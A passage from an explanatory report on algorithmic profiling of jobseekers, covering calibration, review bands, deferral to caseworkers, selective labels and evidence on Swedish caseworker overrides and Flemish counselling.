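A review band based on typical interviews would miss these cases, so an agency needs a quick way to look for them outside the band. Suppose one in 100 people with a predicted employment probability of 0.85 has a circumstance that lowers their chance to 0.15. Finding that person saves 30 units, or 0.3 units per person asked. At 3 units an hour, that justifies spending up to six minutes on each person, enough for a few standard questions but not a full interview.

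### When the score is known to be wrong

If the agency knows how far its scores are off, the caseworker should start from the corrected probability. For the 400 invented jobseekers, that means 0.42 instead of 0.47 and 0.72 instead of 0.85, if the observed shares are the true rates. In the first group, refusing support would then require evidence with a ratio above 1.13. In the second, a ratio below 0.32 would justify support, whereas with the uncorrected score it would have to be below 0.14.

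Because those scores are too extreme, the review band is wider in original scores than in corrected probabilities. After logistic recalibration, corrected probabilities between 0.29 and 0.62 correspond to original scores between about 0.20 and 0.73.

Caseworkers should not try to fix such errors one case at a time. If everyone with a score of 0.47 really has a 42% chance of finding work, all of them should get support, not just those whose caseworker distrusts the model. A single caseworker also could not reliably detect the error. Van den Berg and colleagues report that German caseworkers had about 160 clients each in 2016. Even if all 160 had the same score, the observed share finding work would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point error in the score.

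Informal corrections also become harmful once the agency repairs the model. A caseworker who is used to subtracting 5 points from every score may keep doing so after recalibration. Recalibration is also the better fix for errors that affect one group. If the model overstates the chances of everyone over 50, age does carry information that the score lacks, but the agency should recalibrate the scores for that group so that every older jobseeker benefits.

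### Passing difficult cases to a person

The review band resembles an older idea in statistics, the reject option. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, asked when a machine should decline to classify a character and leave it to a person. The answer was to do so whenever the expected cost of the machine's best guess exceeds the cost of passing the case on. With the costs used here, an agency would refer a jobseeker to a caseworker if

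min(a × (1 − p), b × p) > d

where d is the total cost of referral, including the mistakes the caseworker will still make. For the interview above, mistakes cost about 17 units and the hour costs 3, so d is about 20. The agency would then refer people between 0.36 and 0.56, almost the same range as before.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) explain in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that modern versions often refer cases where the model has low confidence in its predicted outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, these are cases with a predicted probability near 0.5. This suits a threshold of 0.45 but not Sweden's threshold of 0.2, where people at 0.21 need a closer look more than people at 0.50 because they are close to the threshold.

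Learning to defer also predicts how well the caseworker would judge the case. The system learns from past cases where caseworkers made better decisions than the model, and sends them new cases of that kind. If caseworkers were good at judging foreign qualifications, for example, it might send them an engineer with a foreign degree and a predicted probability of 0.70, and leave a more typical jobseeker at 0.47 to the model. The training data would have to include caseworkers' judgements and later outcomes, and the system could become outdated as staff and their habits changed.

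Both methods divide decisions between the model and a person. In the employment services described here, a caseworker normally makes or can change every decision, so the methods are more useful for deciding who gets a long interview.

### Testing whether caseworkers know something the model does not

An agency can test whether its caseworkers have useful private information. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) pair cases that have identical inputs and swap the expert's decisions within each pair. The swaps should usually increase the number of errors if the expert knows something useful beyond the inputs, and otherwise should reduce it about as often as they increase it.

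One study examined doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and compared them with a standard risk score based on nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. The doctors had information that the score lacked, which might have included whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

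Yet the doctors' decisions were less accurate than a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, compared with the doctors' 99%. Experts can have valuable information and still use it poorly, so passing the test does not show that their overrides are good.

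The test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is a problem for employment services because support is meant to help people find work. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where the same problem arises. The adapted test checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later outcomes in ways that administrative data cannot explain. Such a relationship could mean that advisers chose the right students or that their help worked.

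The German results come from a cruder version of the same test. Caseworkers' verdicts still predicted outcomes after allowing for the model's and the jobseeker's forecasts, but only just, with a gap of 7 points and a standard error of 3. Van den Berg and colleagues also found that an algorithm could not fully predict the verdicts from administrative data, and took this as a sign that caseworkers use other information. This second finding is weaker evidence, because partly random verdicts would be just as hard to predict.

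### Why calibration may not be enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that when a caseworker is equally worried about two jobseekers, it can be a mistake to be more willing to support the one with the lower score, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated and the preference seems reasonable.

In this invented example, 400 jobseekers each have a score of 0.50 or 0.60, and their caseworkers have a weak or strong impression of them.

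| Score | Weak impression: found work | Strong impression: found work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 36 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, and at both scores, people who make a strong impression are more likely to find work. But among those who make a weak impression, people with the higher score are less likely to find work than people with the lower one. Perhaps they have long work records, but the caseworker has noticed an injury that now keeps them from their trade. With a threshold of 0.45, the agency should support the people who score 0.60 and make a weak impression, and refuse everyone else.

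A caseworker who treats a higher score as a reason for optimism would not do that. They could either support or refuse all 400 people who make a weak impression. Supporting them all saves 600 units compared with refusing them all, while the best policy saves 900.

A weak impression has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 at a score of 0.50 and 0.38 at a score of 0.60. A caseworker who applies Bayes' rule with one average ratio for everybody will get some of these cases wrong.

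Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when the score, the decision-maker's confidence or both rise. An agency could do this by multicalibrating the model, with caseworkers' impressions as the groups. The caseworker would record an impression before seeing the score, and the system would then show a probability that is right for people with that score and impression. In the example, the four probabilities would be 0.48, 0.52, 0.36 and 0.84, and the caseworker could compare each one with 0.45.

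The practical benefit is less certain. In data on four tasks, such as guessing which city a photo shows, people always did better with a model's help than without it. Even with that help, they beat the model itself only in the task where its confidence was best aligned with theirs.

A later experiment by the same researchers, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), had 703 people guess the colour of a card with help from a model. Those who started with the wrong guess switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. The groups also saw different selections of cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. When the researchers kept the cards the same and used multicalibration to improve alignment, people made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more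 often.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that if a model is aligned, the best policy has one score threshold for each level of the decision-maker's own confidence. This matches the likelihood-ratio rule, under which a caseworker whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 should refuse support only when the score is above 0.62, and one whose evidence has a ratio of 2 should refuse it above 0.29. They also proved that alignment makes the best policy easier to learn from experience, because there are only a few thresholds to find. Their proof assumes that people can see afterwards what either decision would have led to, which caseworkers usually cannot.

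### The case against discretion

Caseworkers do not calculate likelihood ratios, and critics of discretion doubt that their judgement approximates them. Meehl and two colleagues warned in 1989 that experts allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Irrelevant events can also influence decisions. Alur and colleagues cite a study that found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Rambjer finds that Swedish caseworkers' overrides made the allocation of support worse on average.

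Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommendation based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an employment service, confident jobseekers may be better at presenting evidence that gets a refusal reversed.

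The evidence is mixed, however. Lee and colleagues also describe child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation, and the workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. Other research on child welfare hotlines found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

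For each of 19,545 applications, Lee and colleagues showed university admissions officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. But the officers may have paid little attention to the scores, and a caseworker who did the same would be ignoring useful information.

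*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) replies to the critics that what often matters is whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm an organisation could realistically use, rather than whether people beat an algorithm on average. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that human judgement can do this for some kinds of cases, which an organisation can identify in advance, even where the algorithm is better overall.

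That is a good argument for using caseworkers' information, but not necessarily for giving them the final say. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest adding caseworkers' assessments to the model as an input. In the German data, this raised the share of variation in outcomes that the model explained from 13.4% to 14.8%. A model can learn how much weight to give a caseworker's general impression, but it can't learn much about a circumstance that almost never appears in its data, so someone still has to be able to override it.

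An agency can also limit the damage from bad overrides by tying discretion to the score. An override based on no information does 20 times as much damage at a score of 0.85 as at 0.47. Caseworkers could therefore decide freely inside the review band, but have to name a specific fact the model lacks to override a score outside it. Sweden's 2022 restrictions depended on the category instead, so they were the same for a score just past the threshold as for one far from it.

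## How support changes the outcome that was predicted

A jobseeker has one chance of finding work without support and another with it. The chance without support is the baseline probability, p₀. If p₁ is the chance with support, then

benefit = p₁ − p₀

The 0.45 threshold assumes that a course is worth 100 units on average for someone who would otherwise stay unemployed, and nothing for anyone else. That would be right if, for example, a job is worth 500 units and one in five of these people find work because of the course. The course then raises the probability of employment by 0.2 × (1 − p₀), which falls steadily as the baseline probability p₀ rises. Since the course costs 55 units, it is worth giving if this increase is above 55/500, or 0.11. Under this assumption, everyone with a baseline probability below 0.45 should get the course.

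A caseworker who knows something about how much the course would help a jobseeker can compare that benefit directly with the 0.11 limit. The formula gives the jobseeker at 0.47 a benefit of 0.106, just below the limit. But suppose the course includes a forklift licence, and the local warehouses hire only people who have one. If that raises the benefit to 0.20, supporting this person gains 500 × 0.20 − 55 = 45 units, so the caseworker should override the recommendation even if the score of 0.47 is exactly right. Conversely, someone at 0.20 whose back injury rules out the trade taught on the course may have a benefit of only 0.02, and sending them on it would lose 45 units.

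There is less room for such exceptions at a probability of 0.85. The benefit is at most 0.15, because no probability can exceed 1, so the course gains at most 20 units. Above 0.89, the course cannot break even.

### When ranking by need also maximises employment

Rambjer describes a policymaker who wants to allocate support both by need, to the people with the lowest baseline probabilities of employment, and efficiently, to the people who would benefit most. This distinction doesn't arise in some fields. A diagnosis doesn't change whether a patient has the disease, for example, so a more accurate diagnosis is simply better. But employment support is meant to change the outcome, and ranking people by baseline probability is efficient only if the benefit falls steadily as that probability rises.

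Suppose an agency has 100 places on a course and four groups of 100 jobseekers. The table shows how many extra people would find work if one group got all the places, under two invented patterns of benefit from the course.

| Baseline probability | Extra jobs if benefit falls steadily | Extra jobs if benefit peaks in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.47 | 11 | 16 |
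| 0.85 | 3 | 4 |

If the benefit of support falls steadily as the predicted probability rises, giving the places to the people with a predicted probability of 0.15 produces 17 extra jobs, the best possible result. If the benefit peaks in the middle, the same rule produces 3, while a lottery among all 400 people would produce about 9. AMS assumed something like the second pattern when it reserved most support for its middle group.

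If the number of places never changes, the condition is slightly weaker and requires only that nobody above the cutoff would benefit more than anyone below it. Even this is unlikely to hold for everyone, because benefits also vary among people with the same baseline probability.

Rambjer reports that most existing studies find larger effects for people at higher risk of unemployment, but that these studies often compare very broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk. These comparisons reveal little about people near a threshold. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* points out that profiling models identify people at risk without explaining why they are at risk, so they do not directly show which policies would suit them.

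### Who benefits from counselling in Flanders

The most direct evidence comes from Flanders. *At-Risk or Responsive?*, published in September 2026 by the economist Johannes Spinnewijn and three co-authors, uses VDAB's administrative data to study whom job search counselling helps and when to offer it during a spell of unemployment.

The study used three regression discontinuities. Each relies on a cutoff at which the chance of getting support jumps. People just on either side of the cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their later employment measures the effect of the support.

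Counselling raised employment on average, but the effect fell sharply as the predicted risk of long-term unemployment rose. STICERD's *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), a summary of the researchers' October column, reports that counselling has little effect on the people at greatest risk. Selecting people for counselling by risk score alone therefore did worse than choosing them at random.

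The best rules used both the predicted effect of support and the predicted chance of finding a job. According to Spinnewijn and colleagues, the ratio of the first to the second matters most. Suppose a person has a 0.05 chance of finding work in any month. If they find nothing this month, they can expect to search for another 1/0.05 = 20 months. A counselling session that raises this month's chance by 2 points therefore saves 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 months of unemployment on average. For someone with a monthly chance of 0.20, the expected wait is only 5 months, so even a 4-point increase saves just 0.2 months.

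The person with poorer prospects should come first here, even though counselling raises their chance by only half as much as the other person's. If counselling raised their chance by only half a percentage point, it would save them 0.1 months, and the other person should come first.

In a mathematical model fitted to the Flemish data, rules that combined the two predictions produced welfare gains nearly three times as large as those from random assignment, and did much better than VDAB's current practice. VDAB has not tried the rules on real jobseekers, so the threefold figure is less certain than the finding that the effect falls with risk.

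The study also found no sign that counselling becomes less effective for a given person as the months pass. The average effect still changes, because people with good prospects leave sooner. Suppose 500 people with a monthly chance of 0.20 and 500 with a monthly chance of 0.05 register together, and counselling would raise the chance by 4 points in the first group and 2 points in the second. Six months later, about 131 of the first group and 368 of the second are still unemployed. The average increase has dropped from 3 points to 2.5, though the increase for each person is the same. But the average time saved has risen from 0.30 to 0.35 months, because a larger share of those left face a long wait. Whether an agency should delay counselling therefore depends on how strongly the effect falls with risk.

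None of this makes counsellors redundant. In their earlier Flemish paper, Ernst and colleagues found that counsellors appear to have valuable private information.

### Other programmes have other patterns

People with poor job prospects can benefit a great deal from the right programme. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) gave automatic suggestions of suitable occupations to a randomly chosen group of long-term unemployed people searching for jobs online. The suggestions helped people find stable work, and the effect was larger for those who had been unemployed longer.

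One programme offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and above up to two years of fully subsidised work. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) compared people on either side of the age limit and found that participation raised regular, unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points two years after the programme ended. Two years of wages cost far more than a few meetings, so an agency choosing between subsidised work and counselling would have to compare the benefit per unit of money.

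Support can also do harm. An experimental job search programme in Nevada in 2009 increased employment and earnings over eight years, but *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance* (Manoli, Michaelides and Patel) estimates that it lowered long-term employment for roughly 40% of the sample. This share depends on a statistical model, because the effect on an individual can't be observed, but the paper also found a matching rise in disability insurance claims. *Stepping stone or Exit Path* (Arendt and Bolvig, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial of on-the-job training and a few paid hours of work. The programme moved people into part-time work faster, but it permanently increased the share of the most disadvantaged who were on disability pensions. A pension may be the right result for someone who cannot work, but it counts as a failure in a model that predicts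 employment.

The length of the follow-up also matters. Someone on a four-month course has less time to look for work, so the course may lower their chance of finding a job within six months but raise it over two years. Measuring the benefit over the same six months as the score would then give a negative estimate for a course that helps in the longer term.

A simple rule can be enough to select people by how much they would benefit. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) used machine learning to estimate how much time in work different unemployed people in Flanders gained from training over 30 months. Assigning people to programmes with a short decision tree achieved about 70% of the gain from giving each person the programme with the best estimate.

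### The argument for need

An agency may still want to help people with the poorest prospects first. They are likely to be unemployed longest, which makes a job worth more to them, and many people would say they have the strongest claim on a public service even if helping them adds fewer jobs. A government can also set this priority for political reasons. Rambjer reports that the Swedish government moved from broad goals, such as employment growth and the number of people in programmes, to clearly prioritising lower long-term unemployment.

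The agency can account for this priority by giving more weight to jobs for people with poor prospects. If support helps people with mid-range probabilities most, as in the earlier table, 100 places produce 3 extra jobs among people with a predicted probability of 0.15 and 16 among people at 0.47. Giving the first group priority is then right only if one job for them counts for more than five jobs for the second group. Some policymakers might accept that weighting, but they should choose it knowingly.

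A better argument for allocating support by need is that estimates of benefit are a weak reason to turn people away. They are less reliable than predictions of employment, and they cover only the programmes an agency has already tried. People who gain nothing from counselling may gain a lot from subsidised work. The Flemish study similarly concludes that the people who are hardest to help need different support. But the same argument counts against sending them to counselling just because their predicted chances of employment are low.

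### What support does to a calibration check

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 people each have a 0.30 probability of finding work within six months without support. All of them get support, which raises the probability to 0.40, and 400 find work instead of the predicted 300. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1.33, so the model appears to underpredict by ten percentage points, even though its baseline estimates were correct.

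An agency that recalibrated the model on these outcomes could withdraw support from people it helps. Suppose people in another group have a baseline probability of 0.38, and support raises it to 0.48. Recalibration would change their score to 0.48, above the threshold of 0.45, so the next people like them would get no support and would have only a 0.38 chance of employment. The next recalibration would lower the score to 0.38 and bring the support back.

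If a model's training data include people who got support, it estimates people's chances of finding work under the agency's past practice, which may be higher than their chances without help.

One solution is to check calibration only on people who got no support, as Junquera and Kern did with their restricted test set in Catalonia, but those people are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people have a predicted probability of 0.30. The 500 with a health problem have a true baseline probability of 0.20, and the other 500 have a true baseline probability of 0.40. Caseworkers give support to 80% of the people with a health problem and 20% of the rest.

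| | Health problem | No health problem | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| People without support | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of those, found work | 20 | 160 | 180 (36%) |

The model's average prediction of 30% is correct for the whole group, but it looks 6 percentage points too low when compared only with people without support, 36% of whom find work. If caseworkers had preferred to help people with good prospects, the prediction would have looked too high.

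The agency sees what happens without support only for people who did not get it, and someone decided who those people would be. This is called the selective labels problem. Courts have the same problem, because a judge who keeps a defendant in custody never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

If the agency has recorded the information caseworkers used to decide who got support, it can correct for that selection by weighting the people who got none. In the example, one in five people with a health problem got no support, so each of those 100 people counts five times. Four in five of the others got none, so each of those 400 people counts 1.25 times. The weighted number who found work is 20 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 300 out of 1,000, which is the correct 30%.

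Weighting is unreliable if caseworkers also decided whom to support using unrecorded information, such as an impression of the person's motivation. Such information is still a good reason for an override. The method also needs some unsupported people of every kind. If everyone with a health problem had received support, there would be no unsupported people with health problems to give extra weight.

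Randomly assigning jobseekers to caseworkers can deal with unrecorded information. Every caseworker then sees a similar mix of people, but some give support much more often than others, so the differences between caseworkers show what happens as support becomes rarer. Suppose that, among people with a score of 0.30, caseworkers who support 40% see 36% of those they don't support find work, and caseworkers who support 20% see 33% of those they don't support find work. Extending the line to a caseworker who supports nobody gives an average baseline probability of 30%.

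Rambjer estimates how overrides in Sweden changed who received support, using an extrapolation method of this kind that Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed to study judges. The main measure is the conditional employment rate, the share who find work among people left to search on their own. If two selection methods give support to the same share of jobseekers, the one with the higher rate has excluded more of the people who could find work without it. The comparison does not depend on whether the programmes work, because it uses only the outcomes of people who were not in them.

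The method assumes that caseworkers affect jobseekers' outcomes only through the decision about support. That is plausible in Sweden, where caseworkers at central offices make the decision, private companies provide the job search assistance and a separate unit monitors jobseekers. It would be much less plausible in Germany or Switzerland, where the same caseworker may meet a jobseeker repeatedly. The method also assumes that the line keeps its shape beyond the data, which is risky if every caseworker gives support often. The Swedish results cover only central offices, so they leave out people who go to local offices because they need a translator or have no electronic ID.

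An agency can estimate the benefit of support at the threshold without random assignment by comparing people just above and just below it. If the agency followed every recommendation, people with predictions just above 0.45 would get no support and people just below would get it. Suppose 45% of the first group and 53% of the second find work. Support then raises employment at the threshold by 8 percentage points. The model is also well calibrated there, because people just above the threshold find work without support at about the predicted rate.

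Overrides narrow the difference in support between people just below the threshold and those just above it. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second get support, their employment rates might differ by only 4 percentage points. Dividing that by the 50-point difference in support gives a benefit of 8 points for people whose support depended on which side of the threshold they fell. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes at 0.45 and that nobody adjusts inputs to push a score across it. Swedish caseworkers can correct inputs and rerun the model, so an analyst should check whether unusually many scores fall just on one side. The result also does not measure the benefit for people at 0.85.

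The most reliable way to measure how support changes the outcome is to assign it at random. Kentucky did this in the 1990s. It sorted benefit claimants into bands by predicted risk and filled its compulsory services from the highest band down. When the last band had more people than places, a lottery decided who had to attend. Black and colleagues compared the people the lottery picked with those it didn't, and found that the requirement to attend shortened time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks.

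Random assignment can also show who benefits most. The UK government's *Weekly Work Search Review trial* used National Insurance numbers to assign new claimants randomly to weekly or fortnightly reviews of their job search for 13 weeks. Its aim was to find a group who could be identified at the start of a claim and for whom weekly reviews worked particularly well.

Such trials have to be large. With 500 people in each arm, an estimated benefit of 10 points has a standard error of about 3 points. Estimating the difference in benefit between two groups with a standard error of 2 points would take about 9,000 people. This is one reason agencies predict employment instead of benefit. Another is that people object to withholding help at random, though the objection is weaker when places are scarce, since some people would go without anyway.

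### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A prediction is meant to affect what happens through the support it leads to. It can also have effects that are harder to foresee. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. A model predicted how long each newly registered person would be unemployed. Caseworkers first gave their own forecast and then saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients. The canton wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment, partly because caseworkers tended to be too optimistic. Their forecasts averaged about 140 days, and the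 model's about 156.

When caseworkers saw that the model predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those jobseekers left unemployment faster, so the predictions were partly self-fulfilling. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If a model predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not put more effort into people they expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the usual explanation, cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases to improve their results. The blame explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the experiment varied whether caseworkers saw the predictions,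 not whether supervisors did.

This behaviour would also distort a calibration check. The developers trained the Fribourg model on people whose caseworkers had seen no predictions. Once caseworkers saw them, people with good prospects left unemployment sooner than similar people in the training data, so the model's predictions for them would look too pessimistic. Its ranking would probably look better, because the gap in outcomes between people with good and poor prospects had widened.

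Other predictions are self-defeating. In Kentucky, people predicted to use up their benefits had to attend services, and much of the reduction in time on benefits came from people who left early, many of them apparently to avoid those services. Denmark tried to shorten unemployment with information alone. Between 2015 and 2017 it profiled about 40% of new recipients of unemployment insurance and told those at high risk that their outlook was poor, hoping that they would search harder. If such a message works, the model will seem to have overestimated their risk.

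A self-fulfilling prediction can be more harmful because a calibration check does not detect it. Suppose an agency refuses a training course to everyone with a score of 0.20 because it thinks they are too hard to help. If 20% of them then find work, the model is perfectly calibrated for this group. But if 40% would have found work after the course, the refusals kept one in five of them out of a job, and the agency can discover this only by giving some of them the course.

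## What caseworkers do when they can override

The 892 Swedish caseworkers in Rambjer's study overrode the algorithm in 13.5% of 130,705 decisions in 2022. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random. Jobseekers' age, education, country of birth and other recorded characteristics did not predict how often their caseworker overrode the algorithm, so caseworkers with high and low override rates saw similar people.

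### Which recommendations Swedish caseworkers overrode

The average of 13.5% conceals large differences between the three recommendations. This table comes from a slightly larger version of the sample.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Sent to Independent Search | Sent to Job Search Assistance | Sent to Intensive Support | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 | 9% |
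| Job Search Assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 | 68% |
| Intensive Support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 | 74% |

Caseworkers usually agreed when the algorithm recommended that someone search alone. When it recommended support of either kind, they sent more than half of the people to search alone. They also gave support to 10,953 people whom the algorithm would have left alone, so the share with support rose from about 10% to 13%. (The 13.5% leaves out the 2,008 people whom caseworkers moved from one kind of support to the other.)

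The 74% figure is probably an overestimate. The agency's data did not record each decision, so Rambjer inferred most of them from what happened next. If someone recommended for Intensive Support started no programme within three months, the recommendation counts as overridden, even if the caseworker agreed with it and the person found a job before the programme began.

The two zeros show the effect of the approval committee. Caseworkers had more than 124,000 opportunities to put someone into Job Search Assistance against the recommendation, and the data show no case where they did. They took people out of it most of the time, although the agency advised against that too. The committee may also have led caseworkers to put some people into the wrong programme. A caseworker who thought a jobseeker needed a little coaching could choose Intensive Support freely, but needed approval for Job Search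 Assistance.

### Overrides near the threshold

Caseworkers overrode the algorithm most often close to the threshold. They sent about 70% of people to search alone just below it, where the algorithm recommended support, and about the same share just above it, where the algorithm recommended searching alone. The recommendation therefore made no difference to whether jobseekers very close to the threshold got support, since roughly 30% did on either side.

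Caseworkers could not have done this deliberately, because they never saw the score. They probably relied on many of the facts used in the model, such as work history and education. Their judgement would then change gradually as the score rose, while the recommendation switched at the threshold.

A review band would produce a similar pattern by design. But the Swedish data cannot show how caseworkers would use a score if they had one. In the running example, a caseworker who could see 0.47 and 0.85 might override the first refusal more readily than the second, or treat both numbers as proof that the algorithm was right.

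### Whether the overrides helped the people who needed it

Rambjer measures need by the share of people searching alone who found full-time work within six months. Under the caseworkers' decisions, that share was 56.5%. It would have been an estimated 1.3 percentage points higher, after correcting for selective labels, if the same number of people had received support but had been chosen by the algorithm's ranking.

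For every 1,000 people left to search alone, the overrides replaced about 13 who would have found work with 13 who would not.

The paper is inconsistent about whether caseworkers do better than random assignment. Its text puts them 0.5 points below random assignment, while its table of results puts them 0.5 points above. The table must be right, because it also shows that the algorithm beat random assignment by 1.8 points but beat caseworkers by only 1.3, which puts caseworkers 0.5 points above random assignment, and that 71% of caseworkers did better than random.

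The agency's own thresholds did almost as much damage as the overrides. Ranking people by the original score would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points. The agency's thresholds rose with the length of unemployment, which moved support away from high-risk people who had only recently lost their jobs and cut this advantage to 1.8 points.

The recommendations were also fairly weak, so caseworkers often had good reason to doubt the ones for support. Rambjer estimates that 56.6% of the people the algorithm would have left without support would have found full-time work, compared with 55.6% of all jobseekers. Since the algorithm would have left 91% of people without support, these figures imply that roughly 45% of those it picked for support would have found full-time work without it. The 45% is sensitive to rounding, but over two-fifths of those picked had scores below 0.2, so the model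 probably greatly underestimated their chances.

After a correction for chance variation, 20% of caseworkers chose better than the algorithm. The agency would find it hard to identify them. The average caseworker in the study made 147 decisions and left about 128 people to search alone. The employment rate of 128 people has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, three times the gap that Rambjer found.

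As a group, the better caseworkers were no more experienced or better paid than the others. They overrode the algorithm slightly less often (12.2% of cases, compared with 13.9%) and were less likely to add support where it had recommended none. Their jobseekers also had higher employment overall, but this is partly circular, because Rambjer classified caseworkers by the employment of the people they left to search alone, who made up almost nine-tenths of their jobseekers.

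### Whether the overrides cost jobs

Overrides that ignore need could still be good if they give support to the people who benefit most from it. To test this, Rambjer compared the total employment of jobseekers whose caseworkers overrode often with that of jobseekers whose caseworkers rarely did. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.4).

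At twelve months the estimated loss was 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant, but the harm may have persisted. Rambjer had twelve-month data for fewer than half of the decisions, and the interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.7. Total earnings were still about 3% lower after twelve months, a difference that was significant in one of two versions of the analysis.

Most of the early loss came from which people caseworkers chose to support, rather than from the larger number who got support. Caseworkers sent more people on courses, which could account for part of the loss because people on a course have less time to look for work. But leaving out everyone who was in a programme at the time of the follow-up reduced the estimated loss only a little.

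The size of the effect is a little suspicious. If the overrides alone caused it, each one lowered the person's chance of finding full-time work by about 10 points, which is a lot for a decision about coaching or a course. Caseworkers who override often may also differ in some other way that affects jobseekers. Rambjer checked whether they were better or worse at picking a suitable programme and found no clear difference. Separate estimates for adding and removing support were too imprecise to show which kind of override accounted for the effect.

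Rambjer's explanation is that caseworkers try to pick people who would benefit from a programme, but do it badly. Some programmes may also take more than a year to help participants, in which case the overrides would look better with a longer follow-up.

### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers who took someone out of Job Search Assistance had to record why, usually in their own words. Rambjer read and sorted the answers. The table gives the five main reasons for sending people to search alone. Its employment rates are calculated by adding the published differences to the 55.6% average.

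| Reason | People | Found full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | 79% |
| Has good prospects | 502 | 62% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Already gets help from a transition organisation | 295 | 39% |
| Declines the programme | 195 | 24% |

(Transition organisations are run by unions and employers to help people who have been laid off.)

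Nearly three-quarters of these people had secured a job, sat on a board or were already getting help elsewhere. The agency's guidelines normally rule out support in each of these cases, so these overrides hardly reflected disagreement with the prediction. The agency could check for most of these circumstances with a few questions before running the model. That would lower the override rate and make the remaining overrides better evidence of caseworkers' judgement.

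Some of the rules also make caseworkers look worse at predicting than they are. For example, a board member with poor prospects whom the rules bar from the programme lowers the employment rate among people left to search alone, even though the caseworker made no prediction about that person.

Only the 502 people with "good prospects" provide a direct test of caseworkers' forecasts, and they did somewhat better than average. This comparison may understate the caseworkers' skill, because people qualified for Job Search Assistance only after about six months of unemployment or more, so their chances may have been below average to start with. But another table in the paper, which covers just 69 such cases, shows lower employment rates of 35% for caseworkers who did worse than the algorithm and 56% for those who did better. The evidence that caseworkers can spot good prospects is encouraging but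 limited.

The people who declined the programme are the most worrying group, since only about a quarter of them found full-time work. Caseworkers are supposed to consider whether a jobseeker's objections change the assessment, but they can insist on the programme, and a jobseeker who still refuses may lose benefits. A refusal can be sensible, for instance if the programme is a poor fit, but it is not evidence that the person will find work without help.

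### Natives and migrants

The algorithm recommended support for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers gave it to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. They almost doubled the share of natives who got support and barely changed the share of immigrants, although they overrode recommendations for immigrants more often (18% of cases, compared with 12% for natives). They also gave more support to men than to women, whereas the algorithm had recommended slightly more for women.

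Rambjer concludes that the algorithm was biased in favour of immigrants and that caseworkers mostly corrected this. The conclusion assumes that fairness means giving 25% more support to a group whose members are 20% less likely to find work. But when a threshold determines who gets support, a modest difference between groups can produce a larger difference in support, even if every prediction is correct. To show that the algorithm was wrong about immigrants, Rambjer would need to compare the outcomes of immigrants and natives with the same score.

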